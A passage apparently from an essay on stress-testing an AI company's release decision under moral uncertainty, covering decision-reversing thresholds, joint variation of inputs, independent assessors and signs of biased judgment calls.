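Again, the credences affect the limit much less than the scale does. With the company's scale, the limit stays above 0.09% however the company divides its credence, as long as the future-generations view gets at least 1%. The company would therefore learn more from a survey of how people trade losses against gains than from a survey of which theories they hold.

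Reporting the value at which each input reverses the decision is more informative. Here the release fails if the stakes on the rights view exceed about 2,300, the loss on the future-generations view exceeds about 3,300, or the chance of flawed reasoning exceeds about 3.3%. Readers can then ask whether they are confident that the true figure is below each threshold. Few people could be confident that a novel safety argument has less than a 3.3% chance of being wrong.

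Changing one input at a time can still miss a problem. If the chance of flawed reasoning is 2%, the risk is 0.1% and the release passes. If the loss on the future-generations view is twice as large, the limit is 0.083% and the release also passes. With both changes, the release fails because the 0.1% risk exceeds the 0.083% limit. Ziosi and colleagues describe Robust Decision Making, a method planners use for climate and disaster risks that tests each option against many plausible futures at once. The calculation here is simple enough that a computer could easily run it thousands of times.

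The company could cheat by choosing narrow ranges, so outsiders should set the ranges, preferably before anyone knows the results. They should also check whether the company's judgment calls mostly favored release. If ten close calls were unbiased and independent, all ten would favor release only about once in 1,000 times. Real judgment calls are not independent, so that result would not prove bad faith, but the company should have to explain it. Another warning sign is an assumption applied to only one side of the calculation, such as counting a long and secure future as a benefit of success but not as a loss in a catastrophe.

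Some inputs can't be made public, because a detailed estimate of how someone might build a biological weapon could help them build one. An independent assessor could vary those figures privately and publish only whether the changes reverse the decision. But an assessor can vary only the inputs the company included, so the results will not reflect a moral view or a route to disaster that the company never considered.

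If a plausible change to an input reverses the decision, the next step depends on which input it is. A company can reduce doubt about its safety reasoning by running more tests or asking outsiders to look for mistakes, and it should do so before the release. More testing can't settle a moral question, and when the decision depends on one, the company should not expose everyone else to the risk based only on its own answer.
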